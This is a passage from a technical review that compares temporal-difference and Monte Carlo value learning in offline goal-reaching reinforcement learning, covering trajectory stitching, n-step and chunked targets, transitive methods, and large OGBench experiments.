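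DQN often failed because it carried one box toward the goal before moving the others to the intermediate quarter, which produced an arrangement absent from its training data. Such arrangements become more common as boxes are added. An agent that only moves boxes directly between adjacent quarters can encounter every arrangement of one box, but only 41% of the arrangements of three boxes and 20% of those of four, so the critic has to extrapolate the values of the rest.

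#### Moving more boxes than before

The generalized-stitching test used a 5 × 5 grid. Some boxes started on their targets during training, but none did in the test, so the agent had to move more boxes than it had in training. It could do this by passing only through arrangements it had seen in training.

Monte Carlo agents did much better here. Contrastive learning still performed well with four boxes after training that required moving only three. When the agents trained on moving two of three boxes, four of the five did almost as well on the test as in training, and TD-trained DQN showed almost no drop. The exception was Monte Carlo DQN, which also did poorly in training, probably because it explored badly.

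Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute the success of the Monte Carlo agents to stitching within the network's representation. A simpler possible explanation is that the critic learns how much each misplaced box adds to the remaining distance, which would let it estimate the total for three boxes without combining any routes.

### Does a larger critic matter more than the target?

The basic critics had two hidden layers of 256 units. Replacing them with much larger networks with 1,024 units per layer narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both TD and Monte Carlo agents. Bortkiewicz and colleagues concluded that network size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo targets. A quasimetric network, by contrast, lowered the success rate of contrastive learning. The researchers suggested that it had little benefit because every route on the grid is equally long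 in both directions.

The evidence that critic size matters has two weaknesses. The larger critics also had a different architecture, so size wasn't the only change. And the researchers compared sizes only on the generalized test, where most Monte Carlo agents already did well. They didn't check whether a larger critic would help Monte Carlo agents carry boxes to the opposite corner, where TD had its clearest advantage. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, makes the more modest claim that the gap between TD and Monte Carlo narrows with larger networks.

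These agents also collected their own data, about 500 million transitions each. An online agent can discover missing connections by accident. In the crossing example, an agent that starts from A and explores at W will sometimes turn right, and a Monte Carlo learner can then learn from the complete route. This can't happen with fixed data, so the result is only indirect evidence about offline learning. The larger Decision Transformers that Ghugare and colleagues trained on fixed data did not improve.

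### Evidence from fixed data

OGBench, a set of offline goal-reaching tasks, includes datasets designed to require stitching. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) describes OGBench's ant mazes, where each recorded trajectory covers at most four blocks but a test route can cover 30. A route of that length must combine pieces of at least eight trajectories.

*OGBench* (2024) compares contrastive learning with HIQL, a bootstrapped method designed to estimate the optimal value. HIQL was better at stitching. In image-based movement tasks, contrastive learning did better than HIQL when the data contained long trajectories, but worse when it contained short ones that required stitching. But HIQL also divides its policy into two levels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

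A comparison from October 2026 comes closer to doing so. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) train a model to generate states that an agent might reach later, then use these states as extra goals for a policy that imitates recorded actions. This resembles the goal replacement of Ghugare and colleagues, but uses a learned model instead of the distance measure.

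Lawson and colleagues trained the model with both kinds of target. The Monte Carlo version learns only from later states in the same trajectory, so it doesn't generate goals that require stitching. The TD version also learns from its own predictions, which can lead into other trajectories. They found that TD training was crucial for reaching new combinations of starts and goals. With the generated goals, the policy's average success rate rose from 31% to 79% on navigation tasks, from 29% to 56% on image-based tasks and from 13% to 52% on manipulation tasks.

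*QHyer* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. Its offline method estimates Q-values without bootstrapping and uses them to choose which actions to imitate. In an ant maze, the method followed a route that combined parts of different trajectories, while a Decision Transformer strayed off course. The comparison shows individual routes, so it demonstrates that the method can combine parts of trajectories but not how reliably it does so.

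## Can the chain of bootstrapped targets be shortened?

On a route of T steps, one-step TD carries reward information back through a chain of about T bootstrapped updates, while Monte Carlo uses none. Using n-step targets, or action chunks that treat n actions as a single decision, shortens the chain to about T/n updates. Divide-and-conquer methods shorten it to about log₂ T by building the value of a long route from the values of two shorter parts.

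How much this helps depends on the kind of error. Take the earlier 1,000-step chain with a reward of −1 per step, no discounting, and a fit that always returns its target divided by 1.001.

| Method | Bootstrapped updates in a row | Estimate at the start (true value −1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | about 1,000 | −632 |
| Ten-step targets | about 100 | −951 |
| Divide and conquer, splitting at the midpoint | 10 | −990 |
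| Monte Carlo | 0 | −999 |

Each update here shrinks the value by the same percentage, so fewer updates in a row mean a smaller error. If every fit instead adds a fixed error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total error is 100 for one-step TD, 10 for ten-step targets, and 100 for divide and conquer. The last total is so high because building a 1,000-step route from single steps takes 999 joins, and each join adds its own error even though only ten lie in a row. Jeon and Lee similarly prove that the worst-case error bounds for their divide-and-conquer method and for n-step TD grow equally fast with the horizon.

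### What n-step targets gain and lose

An n-step target follows the recorded actions for n steps, and some of them may be worse than what the evaluated policy would choose. The advantage of an action, Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), measures how much better or worse it is than what the policy would do on average. If the estimate at the end of the target is exact and transitions are deterministic, the target's error is the sum of the advantages of the recorded actions after the first. The first action doesn't count because Q(s, a) is by definition the value of taking it. For example, if the second and third actions each have an advantage of −0.5, a three-step target is 1 too low.

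More data won't remove this bias. When the policy is close to optimal, almost no recorded action can be better than its choices, so nearly all the advantages are zero or negative and can't cancel out.

Xu and colleagues combine this bias with the accumulation of residuals in one formula. They divide a chain of T steps into T/n blocks. Each block contributes one residual and n − 1 advantages. The residuals partly cancel, as in one-step TD, while the advantages add up directly. The typical error at the start is then given by

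(error)² ≈ (T/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²T²Ā²

where L is the mean squared TD error for n-step targets and Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions. The table gives the error for a horizon of 1,000 and a loss of 0.01.

| Average advantage | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| −0.0025 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| −0.01 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 9.9 |

An average advantage of −0.0025 could mean that one action in 400 loses 1 unit of reward and the rest lose nothing. Even with data this good, the gain from longer targets is at most about a quarter, which n = 5 already achieves. If one action in 100 loses 1 unit, one-step targets are best.

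As n approaches T, the error approaches T times the size of the average advantage, or 2.5 and 10 in the last two rows. This is the total reward that the recorded actions lose along the chain, so the learner has in effect estimated the value of the behavior policy.

The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the residuals are nearly independent. The table also keeps the loss at 0.01 for every n, although longer targets usually vary more.

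### Extending a target only through good actions

No single n suits a dataset that mixes good and bad actions. Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, therefore chooses the length of each target separately. It trains a model to imitate the behavior policy and samples N actions from this model at each recorded state. If the critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as every sample, the target continues through that action. Otherwise, it stops there and uses an estimate. The target is

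Yₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γcₜ₊₁[Yₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

where the gate c is 1 if the recorded action passes the comparison and 0 if it fails. The algorithm works backward through a window of recorded steps, so it already has Yₜ₊₁ when it computes Yₜ. Suppose the reward is 0, there is no discounting, and the critic gives a value of 5 to both the next state and the recorded action there. If later rewards have raised that action's own target to 7, an open gate gives a target of 5 + (7 − 5) = 7, and a closed gate gives 5.

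Cutting targets at selected actions could change the values that training converges to. When the learner stores values in a table, importance sampling theory shows that this won't happen if the gate c doesn't exceed π(a|s)/β(a|s), the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action. Many modern policies can generate actions but don't provide their probabilities. Xu and colleagues avoid needing them by considering a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to β(a|s) exp(τQ(s, a)). The behavior policy's probability then cancels from the ratio, leaving only Q-values. As τ grows, the policy concentrates on the best action, and the largest permitted gate becomes the comparison of Q-values that HQL uses.

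They also tested gates with finite τ, which give partial weight to actions that are nearly as good as the best sample. Average success was 36% with every gate open, 57% with the best of these softer gates and 61% with the strict comparison, though each figure comes from one training run per task.

#### Results on a chain and on robot tasks

The combination lock is a chain where one action leads to the next state and the other returns the agent to the start. The researchers knew the exact values, so they could measure the value error directly. On data without wrong actions, the error of one-step TD grew about a thousandfold as the chain lengthened from 512 to 4,096 steps. Targets of 64 steps avoided this growth but became very inaccurate once the recorded windows contained some wrong actions. On this corrupted data, HQL was more accurate than both at every length.

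For a chain eight times as long, the formula predicts an error only 2.8 times as large at constant loss, but the error grew a thousandfold. The residuals must also have been larger, or more often of the same sign, on the longer chains.

On six OGBench environments, HQL averaged a 74% success rate, compared with 49% for eight-step TD, the best fixed-length method. A version with the same windows but no gate did worst. These scores are from the end of training, which consisted of a million updates on fixed data and then a million steps online. After the offline phase alone, HQL averaged 40%, compared with 34% for long-horizon Q-learning, which penalizes a one-step critic when its estimates violate inequalities spanning several steps. In the giant ant maze, HQL's success rate rose from 1% after the offline phase to 87% after online training.

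Of HQL's targets, 77% stopped after one step, 17% stopped after two, and none went beyond six of the 16 available steps. Since HQL doesn't extend targets far, Xu and colleagues conclude that it helps by choosing which ones to extend. But the gate opened about as often as chance would predict. With N = 4, a recorded action that is no better or worse on average than the samples beats all four with probability 1/5, so about 80% of targets would stop after one step by chance. The gate also relies on the critic's ranking, so it is unreliable where the critic ranks actions badly.

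### Predicting the agent's own future

Another way to avoid the bias from recorded actions is to predict where the agent's own policy would lead. A learned model of the environment can do this one step at a time, but to look 50 steps ahead it must process its own output 49 times, and its errors accumulate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) trains a generative model that takes the number of steps n as input and directly produces a possible state n steps ahead.

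To compute a value target, the algorithm draws a random number of steps n, with small values more likely, and generates one state n steps ahead. It combines the predicted reward and the value estimate at that state, weighted so that the result equals a truncated TD(λ) target on average. The rewards therefore come from the policy under evaluation, whereas an n-step target uses rewards from the behavior policy.

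The method still bootstraps, both in the value estimate at the generated state and in the model itself. The model learns to predict n + 1 steps from one state by matching its own n-step prediction from the next state, so an error in a short prediction can carry over into longer ones. Chung and colleagues reduce this risk by capping n, starting with short horizons and lengthening them during training, and sometimes using recorded actions to keep the predictions near the data. On 100 OGBench tasks, the method's average success rate was 14% higher than the strongest competitor's.

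### Treating several actions as one decision

An action-chunking critic estimates the value of a sequence of k actions, Q(sₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁). Its target is the discounted sum of the k recorded rewards plus γᵏ times an estimate k steps later. Because the critic's input includes all k actions, a bad later action lowers the value of sequences that contain it without lowering the value of the first action in general. The chain of updates is k times shorter, and the bias from the n-step formula disappears.

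The agent must then carry out each sequence without reacting to what happens meanwhile. This creates a new bias when transitions are random. Suppose a driver always drives on if a traffic light turns green and stops if it turns red. In the records, the sequence "approach, drive on" occurs only with green lights, so the critic gives it a high value. An agent that committed to this sequence in advance would drive through red lights too.

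Long action sequences are also hard to search. The simulated humanoid has 21 control dimensions, so a chunk of eight actions has 168. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, Q-chunking, a 2025 method that uses such a critic, scored 0% on both humanoid mazes. On two manipulation environments with only 40 dimensions per chunk, it reached 100% after online training. Adding HQL's gate to chunked actions raised the average over all six environments from 45% to 81%.

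Combining chunks with subgoals can shorten the chain further. In *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, a high-level value function bootstraps once every c steps, and a low-level controller reaches each subgoal in chunks of k actions. The total number of updates is T/c + c/k, with the first term from the high level and the second from the low level. This total is smallest at c = √(Tk), where it equals 2√(T/k). With T = 1,000 and k = 10, placing subgoals 100 steps apart gives 10 + 10 = 20 updates, compared with 100 for chunks alone and about 63 for subgoals alone. This count assumes that the two levels have equal errors and ignores how they affect each other during training.

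*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) keeps an agent that chooses one action at a time and uses chunks only to guide its critic. The method trains a chunked critic separately and adds a penalty to the one-step critic's TD loss when the two disagree. The penalty uses an expectile, so it penalizes the one-step estimate more when it is below the chunked one. β controls the penalty's strength.

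In their analysis, the bound on the mean squared error at γ = 0.99 without guidance is about 50 times the variance of the noise in one update. Guidance with β = 0.1 reduces this part to 4.3 times the variance, but adds 83% of the chunked critic's own squared error to the bound, along with a term for the interaction between the two.

On six groups of OGBench manipulation tasks, the guided critic averaged 76% success, compared with 71% for the best competing chunked method and 38% for the one-step method that Song and colleagues built on. The improvement was largest when a robot had to arrange three cubes, where success rose from 10% to 94%. But on navigation tasks, guidance lowered average success from 49% to 35%. Chunked policies do poorly at walking, which needs quick reactions, and the researchers suspect that guidance from an unreliable chunked critic made the one-step critic less accurate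 there.

### Building long routes from shorter ones

All of these methods except the hierarchy shorten the chain by a constant factor or leave most targets at one step. Transitive RL, which performed well on very long goal-reaching tasks, can go further because it combines values for different goals. In a deterministic environment, the best value for reaching g from s is γ raised to the shortest distance between them. Distances obey the triangle inequality, and adding exponents multiplies powers, so for any intermediate state w

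V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, w) × V*(w, g)

The two sides are equal if w lies on a shortest route. At γ = 0.99, a 20-step route to w has a value of 0.818 and a 30-step route from w to g has a value of 0.740. Their product, 0.605, is the value of a 50-step route.

The idea of learning from such products dates back to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work. With a table, a learner can set each value to the highest product over all intermediate states and repeat until the values are correct. With a neural network, the maximum over so many states favors overestimates, just as Q-learning's maximum over actions does. Earlier methods that took this maximum without additional planning had mostly worked only on small mazes and grids.

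Park and colleagues make three changes to deal with this:

- **Subgoals from the same trajectory.** The algorithm picks two states sᵢ and sⱼ from a recorded trajectory and a random state sₖ between them. The target for Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, sⱼ) is Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, sₖ) × Q(sₖ, aₖ, sⱼ). Choosing subgoals at random from the whole dataset made performance much worse.
- **An expectile instead of a maximum.** The loss is an expectile loss like IQL's, with τ = 0.7. An ordinary average worked well in a medium-sized humanoid maze, but the expectile was crucial in the giant one.
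- **More weight on short segments.** The algorithm can divide each loss by (1 + d)^λ, where d is the estimated distance. At λ = 0.5, a pair of states 99 steps apart gets a tenth of the full weight. The purpose is to make short values accurate before longer ones depend on them.

The weighting often helped on standard tasks, but it can't explain the results on the three longest tasks, where the researchers set λ to zero.

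Random subgoals rarely split a segment in half. On average, the longer part is at most three quarters of the original length. If we follow the longer part at each split, a 1,000-step segment takes at most 24 splits on average to reach single steps, compared with ten when every split is at the midpoint. Jeon and Lee confirm that the average depth grows with the logarithm of the horizon but note that the worst case is still linear. If every split removed only one step, the chain would be as long as in one-step TD.

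Transitive RL still bootstraps. Each target is the product of two of the learner's own estimates, which come from a target network. Only segments of at most one step have exact values. If both estimates are 10% too high, the target is 21% too high.

### Lucky transitions and missing targets

Transitive RL assumes that the agent can repeat any recorded transition whenever it likes. Chowdhury and colleagues show what happens when this is false. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. At γ = 0.99, the true value before entering the teleporter is

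½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ = 0.938

The product rule with an exact maximum gives 0.99² = 0.980, because it treats the recorded move to A as something the agent can choose. That value corresponds to a distance of 2 steps, while the true value corresponds to 6.4. More data won't correct the error, since the rule converges to the value of the luckiest possible route. Transitive RL's expectile would reduce the error. The two outcomes have targets of 0.980 and 0.895, and if they are equally common among the training pairs, the 0.7 expectile is about 0.955.

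Transitive RL also has no target for a state and a goal unless the goal comes after the state on some trajectory. In the earlier example of two crossing trajectories, it would never train the value of reaching the right-hand reward from A. The network could estimate that value only by generalizing.

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, GTRL, addresses both problems by adding one-step TD. It draws half of its goals from the whole dataset and gives each a SARSA target, γQ(s′, a′, g). It fits an ordinary average to these targets, so lucky and unlucky outcomes get equal weight. When the goal lies ahead on the same trajectory, GTRL uses the larger of the product and the one-step target, and keeps the 0.7 expectile.

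GTRL multiplies the loss for goals from the same trajectory by Q(s, a, g)/[γQ(s′, a′, g)] to correct their hindsight bias. In the teleporter example, exact values give a weight of 0.957 after a move to A and 1.047 after a move to B.

These changes don't guarantee the correct value. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, without function approximation, GTRL's estimate lies between the behavior policy's value and the value of the luckiest route. In the teleporter example, the estimate could therefore be anywhere from 0.938 to 0.980. The table shows average success rates on the nineteen OGBench tasks they tested.

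| Tasks | GTRL | Transitive RL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with random teleporters | 42.2% | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| Five that require stitching | 35.2% | 9.8% | 24.8% |
| Ten standard deterministic tasks | 72.7% | 55.2% | 53.5% |

GTRL improved on Transitive RL more in the deterministic and stitching tasks than in the teleporter mazes, so supplying the missing targets seems to have mattered more than correcting for luck. Removing the goals from other trajectories lowered success by up to 61 percentage points on deterministic tasks and up to 20 on random ones. But in a large maze where the agent is a single point and must stitch, the quasimetric method QRL reached 84% success, while no other method, including GTRL, exceeded 34%.

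The added targets also bring back part of the long chain. The product rule applies only to pairs with a subgoal on a shared trajectory, so other pairs still depend on one-step updates.

### Training short segments before long ones

Jeon and Lee's recursive method, DCRL, trains the learner on nearer goals before distant ones. It splits a recorded segment at its midpoint, splits the halves again, and continues down to single steps. It then trains on the pieces from shortest to longest. An eight-step segment gives eight single steps, then four two-step segments, two four-step segments and finally the whole segment. The algorithm processes 128 such segments in parallel, so each training batch still contains a mixture of lengths.

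Each target is the product of the values of the two halves, without a maximum or an expectile, so this part of the method learns how long the recorded route took, even if a shorter one exists. To find shorter routes, DCRL also trains the same critic with an expectile on n-step targets, using goals from the whole dataset. Average success on ten standard tasks was 68% with both the recursive order and the n-step targets, 45% without the n-step targets, and 39% without the recursive order.

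Jeon and Lee used a version of the combination lock with many possible goals to separate the effect of training order from that of the shorter chain. They trained the same midpoint products in random order and compared the results with the bottom-up version. At 1,024 steps, the average errors on long routes were similar, 1.6 steps for random order and 1.8 for bottom-up. At 2,048 steps, the error for random order was 9.1, the same as for 64-step TD, while the bottom-up error had hardly grown. At that length, the shorter chain gave no advantage unless the learner also trained the parts first.

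Results in the giant humanoid maze support the same conclusion. Random splits, which make the chain longer and less even, lowered the method's success rate only from 93% to 92%, while training long segments before short ones lowered it to 18%.

On five of the longest OGBench tasks, DCRL averaged 64%, SHARSA 55% and Transitive RL 45%. SHARSA, which has separate high-level and low-level policies, did better than DCRL at moving cubes, with 74% against DCRL's 37% when there were four cubes. The cube tasks have shorter horizons than the giant maze, so the length of the chain can't be the only difficulty. Like Transitive RL, DCRL assumes deterministic transitions, because with random ones the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

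## Which does better on the same fixed data?

On standard-size datasets, neither TD nor Monte Carlo consistently does better. On very long tasks with huge datasets, one-step TD has done badly, while Monte Carlo and multi-step bootstrapped targets have done much better. However, most comparisons don't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, because the methods may also differ in which policy's value they estimate, how they fit it and how they choose actions.

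### One step of policy improvement or many

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that improves the policy only once, using the behavior policy's value. On many standard tasks, it matched or beat methods that repeatedly evaluate and improve a new policy.

This isn't evidence against bootstrapping. The method avoids off-policy evaluation, and a learner can do that while still bootstrapping, for example by using SARSA to fit the behavior policy's value.

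*Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet, 2021) reports a similar test within a single algorithm, CRR. CRR trains a critic with TD and then imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic rates highly. Its TD target normally uses a next action from the policy it is learning. The test replaced that action with the next action in the data, which turns the target into SARSA's.

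The comparison used 15 D4RL datasets, ranging from random to expert behavior. The SARSA version did worse on only one, which came from a random policy, but it did much worse there. A random policy usually follows even a good action with bad ones, so its values may be a poor guide to what a better policy could achieve.

Comparing CRR with AWR (advantage-weighted regression) comes closer to testing bootstrapping. Both imitate recorded actions with exponential weights, but CRR calculates the weights from its TD-trained critic, while the original AWR relies mostly on observed returns. Blondé and colleagues ranked both among the three strongest of nine methods, and CRR beat its competitors on all but a handful of datasets. This favors TD, though AWR was competitive and the two methods differ in other details.

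Some of these datasets can't distinguish well between value targets. On the expert data, plain imitation earned high returns without learning any values.

### Different winners on different tasks

In their work on Transitive RL, Park and colleagues ran three established methods on ten standard OGBench environments, with five test goals in each. IQL uses one-step TD, while contrastive learning and the quasimetric method QRL don't use bootstrapped targets. The table gives average success rates over four training runs.

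| Environment | IQL | Contrastive | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze, large | 34% | 33% | 7% |
| Ant maze, large | 37% | 85% | 67% |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 36% | 72% | 18% |
| Humanoid maze, large | 5% | 28% | 3% |
| Ant moving a ball | 77% | 35% | 13% |
| One cube | 95% | 63% | 6% |
| Two cubes | 64% | 35% | 1% |
| Several kinds of object | 61% | 26% | 6% |
| Puzzle with 9 buttons | 98% | 5% | 1% |
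| Puzzle with 16 buttons | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 54% | 38% | 12% |

Contrastive learning did best in all three mazes with a walking robot, while IQL did best at moving a ball and in all five environments with a robot arm. Long routes through a maze give bootstrapping errors more steps to accumulate, which could explain part of this pattern.

But IQL and contrastive learning differ in more than their targets. IQL gives more weight to the better recorded actions, while contrastive learning uses a classifier to evaluate the behavior policy.

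Results can differ even more between methods with the same type of target. IVL resembles IQL but learns only a state value, not a Q-function. Both use one-step TD, yet IVL solved 2% of the nine-button puzzles and IQL solved 98%. In the point maze, an imitation policy that learned no values reached 71%, well above every value-based method, so we can infer little about the targets of IQL and contrastive learning from their near tie there.

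### A long chain with known values

Nobody knows the true values in robot tasks, so a low success rate could come from a bad critic or a bad policy. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park and colleagues used the combination lock to investigate why one-step TD had done badly on such tasks. Xu and colleagues later tested HQL on the same lock. The lock is a chain of states, and a wrong action anywhere on it sends the agent back to the start. Each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, so without discounting, the true value of the correct action is minus the number of steps remaining.

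The researchers trained Q-learning networks with 1-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. They numbered the states in a random order and gave the network each state's number in binary. States with similar codes can therefore be far apart on the chain, so the network has many chances to confuse states with very different values.

Each learner had data that suited it. The one-step learner's data included every state and action equally often, while the 64-step learner's data consisted of runs of 64 correct actions or 64 incorrect ones. The 64-step learner couldn't have used isolated transitions, and the one-step learner did worse on the runs.

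The two learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner had much larger value errors. These value errors increased with distance from the end of the lock, as we would expect if they accumulated from state to state. The one-step learner's success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks gave little or no improvement.

The experiment is strong evidence that a long chain of updates can make the values inaccurate even when every TD error looks acceptable. It doesn't compare TD with Monte Carlo, since both learners bootstrap. The data also suited 64-step targets because no run mixed correct and incorrect actions. Xu and colleagues found such targets very inaccurate on corrupted data that did mix them.

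### A thousand times more data

In the robot experiments that prompted this test, the researchers asked whether one-step TD would succeed on difficult tasks with enough data. They generated up to one billion transitions for each of four OGBench tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In one task, a humanoid robot must walk through a giant maze, and in another, a robot arm must rearrange eight cubes. The other two are 20-button and 24-button versions of the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbors.

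Scripted policies that weren't given the test goals collected the data by walking to random places, moving random cubes or pressing random buttons. The main one-step TD method was SAC+BC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. The table compares its success rate on the 20-button puzzle with those of three alternatives, each after five million training updates.

| Transitions | SAC+BC, one-step | SAC+BC, 25-step | Contrastive | SHARSA |
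|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 0% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 15% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 19% | 96% |

With one million transitions, only one-step TD and IQL, which is also a one-step TD method, scored above zero. IQL reached 8%. With ten million or more, 25-step targets and SHARSA scored far higher, while one-step TD gained almost nothing from the extra data. Its score of about 19% came almost entirely from a single test goal. With ten million transitions, it reached that goal 97% of the time and never reached the other four.

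The amount of data matters so much partly because 20 buttons have about a million possible patterns. The largest dataset for each robot-arm task contains roughly ten million separate movements, such as button presses, or about ten per pattern. A dataset of one million transitions contains only about 10,000 movements, so it can cover at most around 1% of the patterns. However, the researchers chose each method's settings using the largest dataset, and different settings might have helped the other methods with less data.

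Larger models didn't solve the problem. SAC+BC networks with up to 591 million parameters, about 35 times as many as the originals, took eight days to train. Success improved on some tasks but stayed well below 100%, and the arm still couldn't arrange the eight cubes. Transformers, more Q-networks, different learning rates and larger batches didn't fix the problem on all the tasks either. Neither did a loss that lets the gradient flow through the target, as in Baird's residual gradient method.

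On easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved with more data. This makes it less likely that the data collection or the code was at fault.

### What longer targets and subgoals added

The 25-step version of SAC+BC had the same network size and type of loss as the one-step version. The maze and cube tasks used 50 steps instead of 25. The comparison also included methods that split the policy into two levels, one choosing subgoals and the other choosing actions to reach them.

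SHARSA is a two-level method that learns values with n-step SARSA. It works as follows:

1. A generative model learns to imitate which state the recorded trajectories reached n steps later. It proposes 32 such states as possible subgoals.
2. A value function estimates how useful each subgoal is for reaching the final goal. Its target combines n recorded rewards with an estimate at the state n steps later.
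3. SHARSA picks the subgoal with the highest value.
4. A second model imitates the recorded actions that led toward subgoals of this kind.

Double SHARSA adds a second value function to choose among possible actions. The table gives the results with one billion transitions. The maze scores come from one million training updates and the others from five million.

| Method | Humanoid maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Eight cubes |
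|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, one-step | 5% | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| SAC+BC, n-step | 82% | 71% | 36% | 0% |
| Contrastive | 62% | 19% | 12% | 0% |
| Two-level imitation, no values | 19% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| SHARSA | 48% | 96% | 71% | 21% |
| Double SHARSA | 59% | 98% | 72% | 16% |

Lengthening the target raised SAC+BC's success from 5% to 82% in the maze. The gains on the puzzles took longer to appear. After one million updates on the 20-button puzzle, the one-step version scored 19% and the 25-step version scored 20%.

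The imitation policy has the same two levels as SHARSA but doesn't rank the subgoals, so comparing the two shows how much SHARSA's values contribute. Adding the values raised success on the 20-button puzzle from 5% to 96%. On the cubes, the values didn't help, and every method without a second level failed completely. The policy therefore seems to need a simpler decision to learn on the cubes, whatever the value target.

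Subgoals also make it easier to tell good choices from bad ones. Suppose a goal is 3,000 steps away and is worth 1 on arrival. With the study's discount factor of 0.999, its present value is about 0.050. An action that wastes one step lowers this by only 0.00005, so a small error in the estimated value can hide the difference. A subgoal that wastes 50 steps lowers it by about 0.0024, roughly 50 times as much.

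SHARSA still bootstraps its values, which estimate the behavior policy's returns. Replacing SARSA with IQL didn't improve the results, which agrees with the earlier finding that one step of policy improvement can work well. For these tasks, shortening the chain of updates helped much more than trying to estimate the value of the best possible policy.

### Changing the target alone

The clearest comparison between TD and Monte Carlo comes from Park and colleagues' later study of Transitive RL, which used the humanoid maze and the two large puzzles. They trained one-step TD, Monte Carlo regression on distances, and Transitive RL with the same data, network size, discount factor, choice of goals, and method of turning values into a policy. They tuned only the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

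Each learner had one billion transitions and one million updates. The table gives success rates averaged over four training runs. The last three rows show established methods that were not part of the controlled comparison.

| Method | Humanoid maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 3% | 19% | 13% |
| Monte Carlo | 79% | 47% | 37% |
| Transitive RL | 79% | 97% | 51% |
| IQL (one-step TD) | 3% | 20% | 17% |
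| Contrastive | 62% | 1% | 0% |
| QRL | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Monte Carlo did much better than one-step TD on all three tasks. On the 20-button puzzle, one-step TD again succeeded mainly on one goal, with a success rate of 84% on that goal and at most 4% on each of the others. Monte Carlo's success rates on the five goals were 100%, 67%, 8%, 50% and 8%. Transitive RL's were all at least 88%.

In the maze, Monte Carlo and Transitive RL had the same average success rate across five routes. On one route, Monte Carlo succeeded 83% of the time and Transitive RL 44%, but Transitive RL did at least as well on the other four. On the 24-button puzzle, every method failed on the last goal.

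Contrastive learning and QRL also avoid TD, but they almost never solved the puzzles. The gap between Monte Carlo regression and contrastive learning is especially large, even though both learn from later states on the same trajectory. Training time may explain part of this gap. With five million updates in the earlier study, contrastive learning reached 19% and 12% on the two puzzles, still well below the regression scores.

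Avoiding bootstrapping wasn't necessary either. The researchers also tried targets of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps. The best length for each task roughly matched Transitive RL, and so beat plain Monte Carlo on the puzzles. But no single length was best on every task, so the researchers had to search for the right one each time, which Transitive RL didn't require.

These results also depend on how the learner turns values into actions. After the same number of updates, the 25-step version of SAC+BC solved only 20% of the 20-button puzzles. SAC+BC adjusts its actions by following the gradient of the Q-values, while on the puzzles the learners in the controlled comparison generated 32 possible actions and picked the best.

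### Was the comparison fair to one-step TD?

Two features of the controlled experiment may have hurt one-step TD. The first is that all the training goals came from later in the same trajectory, so the TD learner, like Transitive RL, had no targets for goals that only another trajectory reached. This made the comparison cleaner but removed one of TD's main advantages, its ability to stitch trajectories together.

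The results for IQL and SAC+BC suggest that this was not the main problem. Both drew 30% of their goals at random from the whole dataset, yet neither exceeded 20% on any of the three tasks. A target for a randomly drawn goal is useful only if accurate estimates reach it through the chain of updates.

The other possible handicap is that training was too short. The target network moved 0.5% of the way toward the main network after each update, so it was about 200 updates behind on average. Some routes through the maze take 3,000 steps. If information about the goal had to travel back along such a route one step at a time, this lag alone would account for about 600,000 of the one million updates, compared with about 12,000 for 50-step targets. These figures are rough because a network can spread information faster by generalizing.

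Unfinished training could therefore explain part of the result in the maze. In the earlier study, training SAC+BC for 25 million updates instead of five million improved its maze score but made no significant difference on the other three tasks.

### Conditions that favor longer targets

All these large tests involve reaching a goal in an environment with almost no randomness. This suits Monte Carlo because its targets have no reward noise. If a trajectory reaches a goal 1,000 steps later, the target at γ = 0.999 is always 0.37. The target varies only when trajectories take different routes. In Cheikhi and Russo's simulation, every step added noise and TD was much more accurate, so the goal-reaching tests leave out the conditions where TD's lower variance should help most.

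The quality of the recorded actions matters too. In the maze data, a noisy expert moves the robot toward random destinations, so a 50-step segment is likely to be an efficient walk toward one of them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods and SHARSA assume nearly optimal behavior within short segments. Data with frequent clumsy movements would make long targets too low.

The datasets also had unusually good coverage, with many movements in all parts of the maze and many button patterns. The researchers left out some test goals that would have required generalization beyond the data. A hospital or company, by contrast, may have records of only a few treatments or routines.

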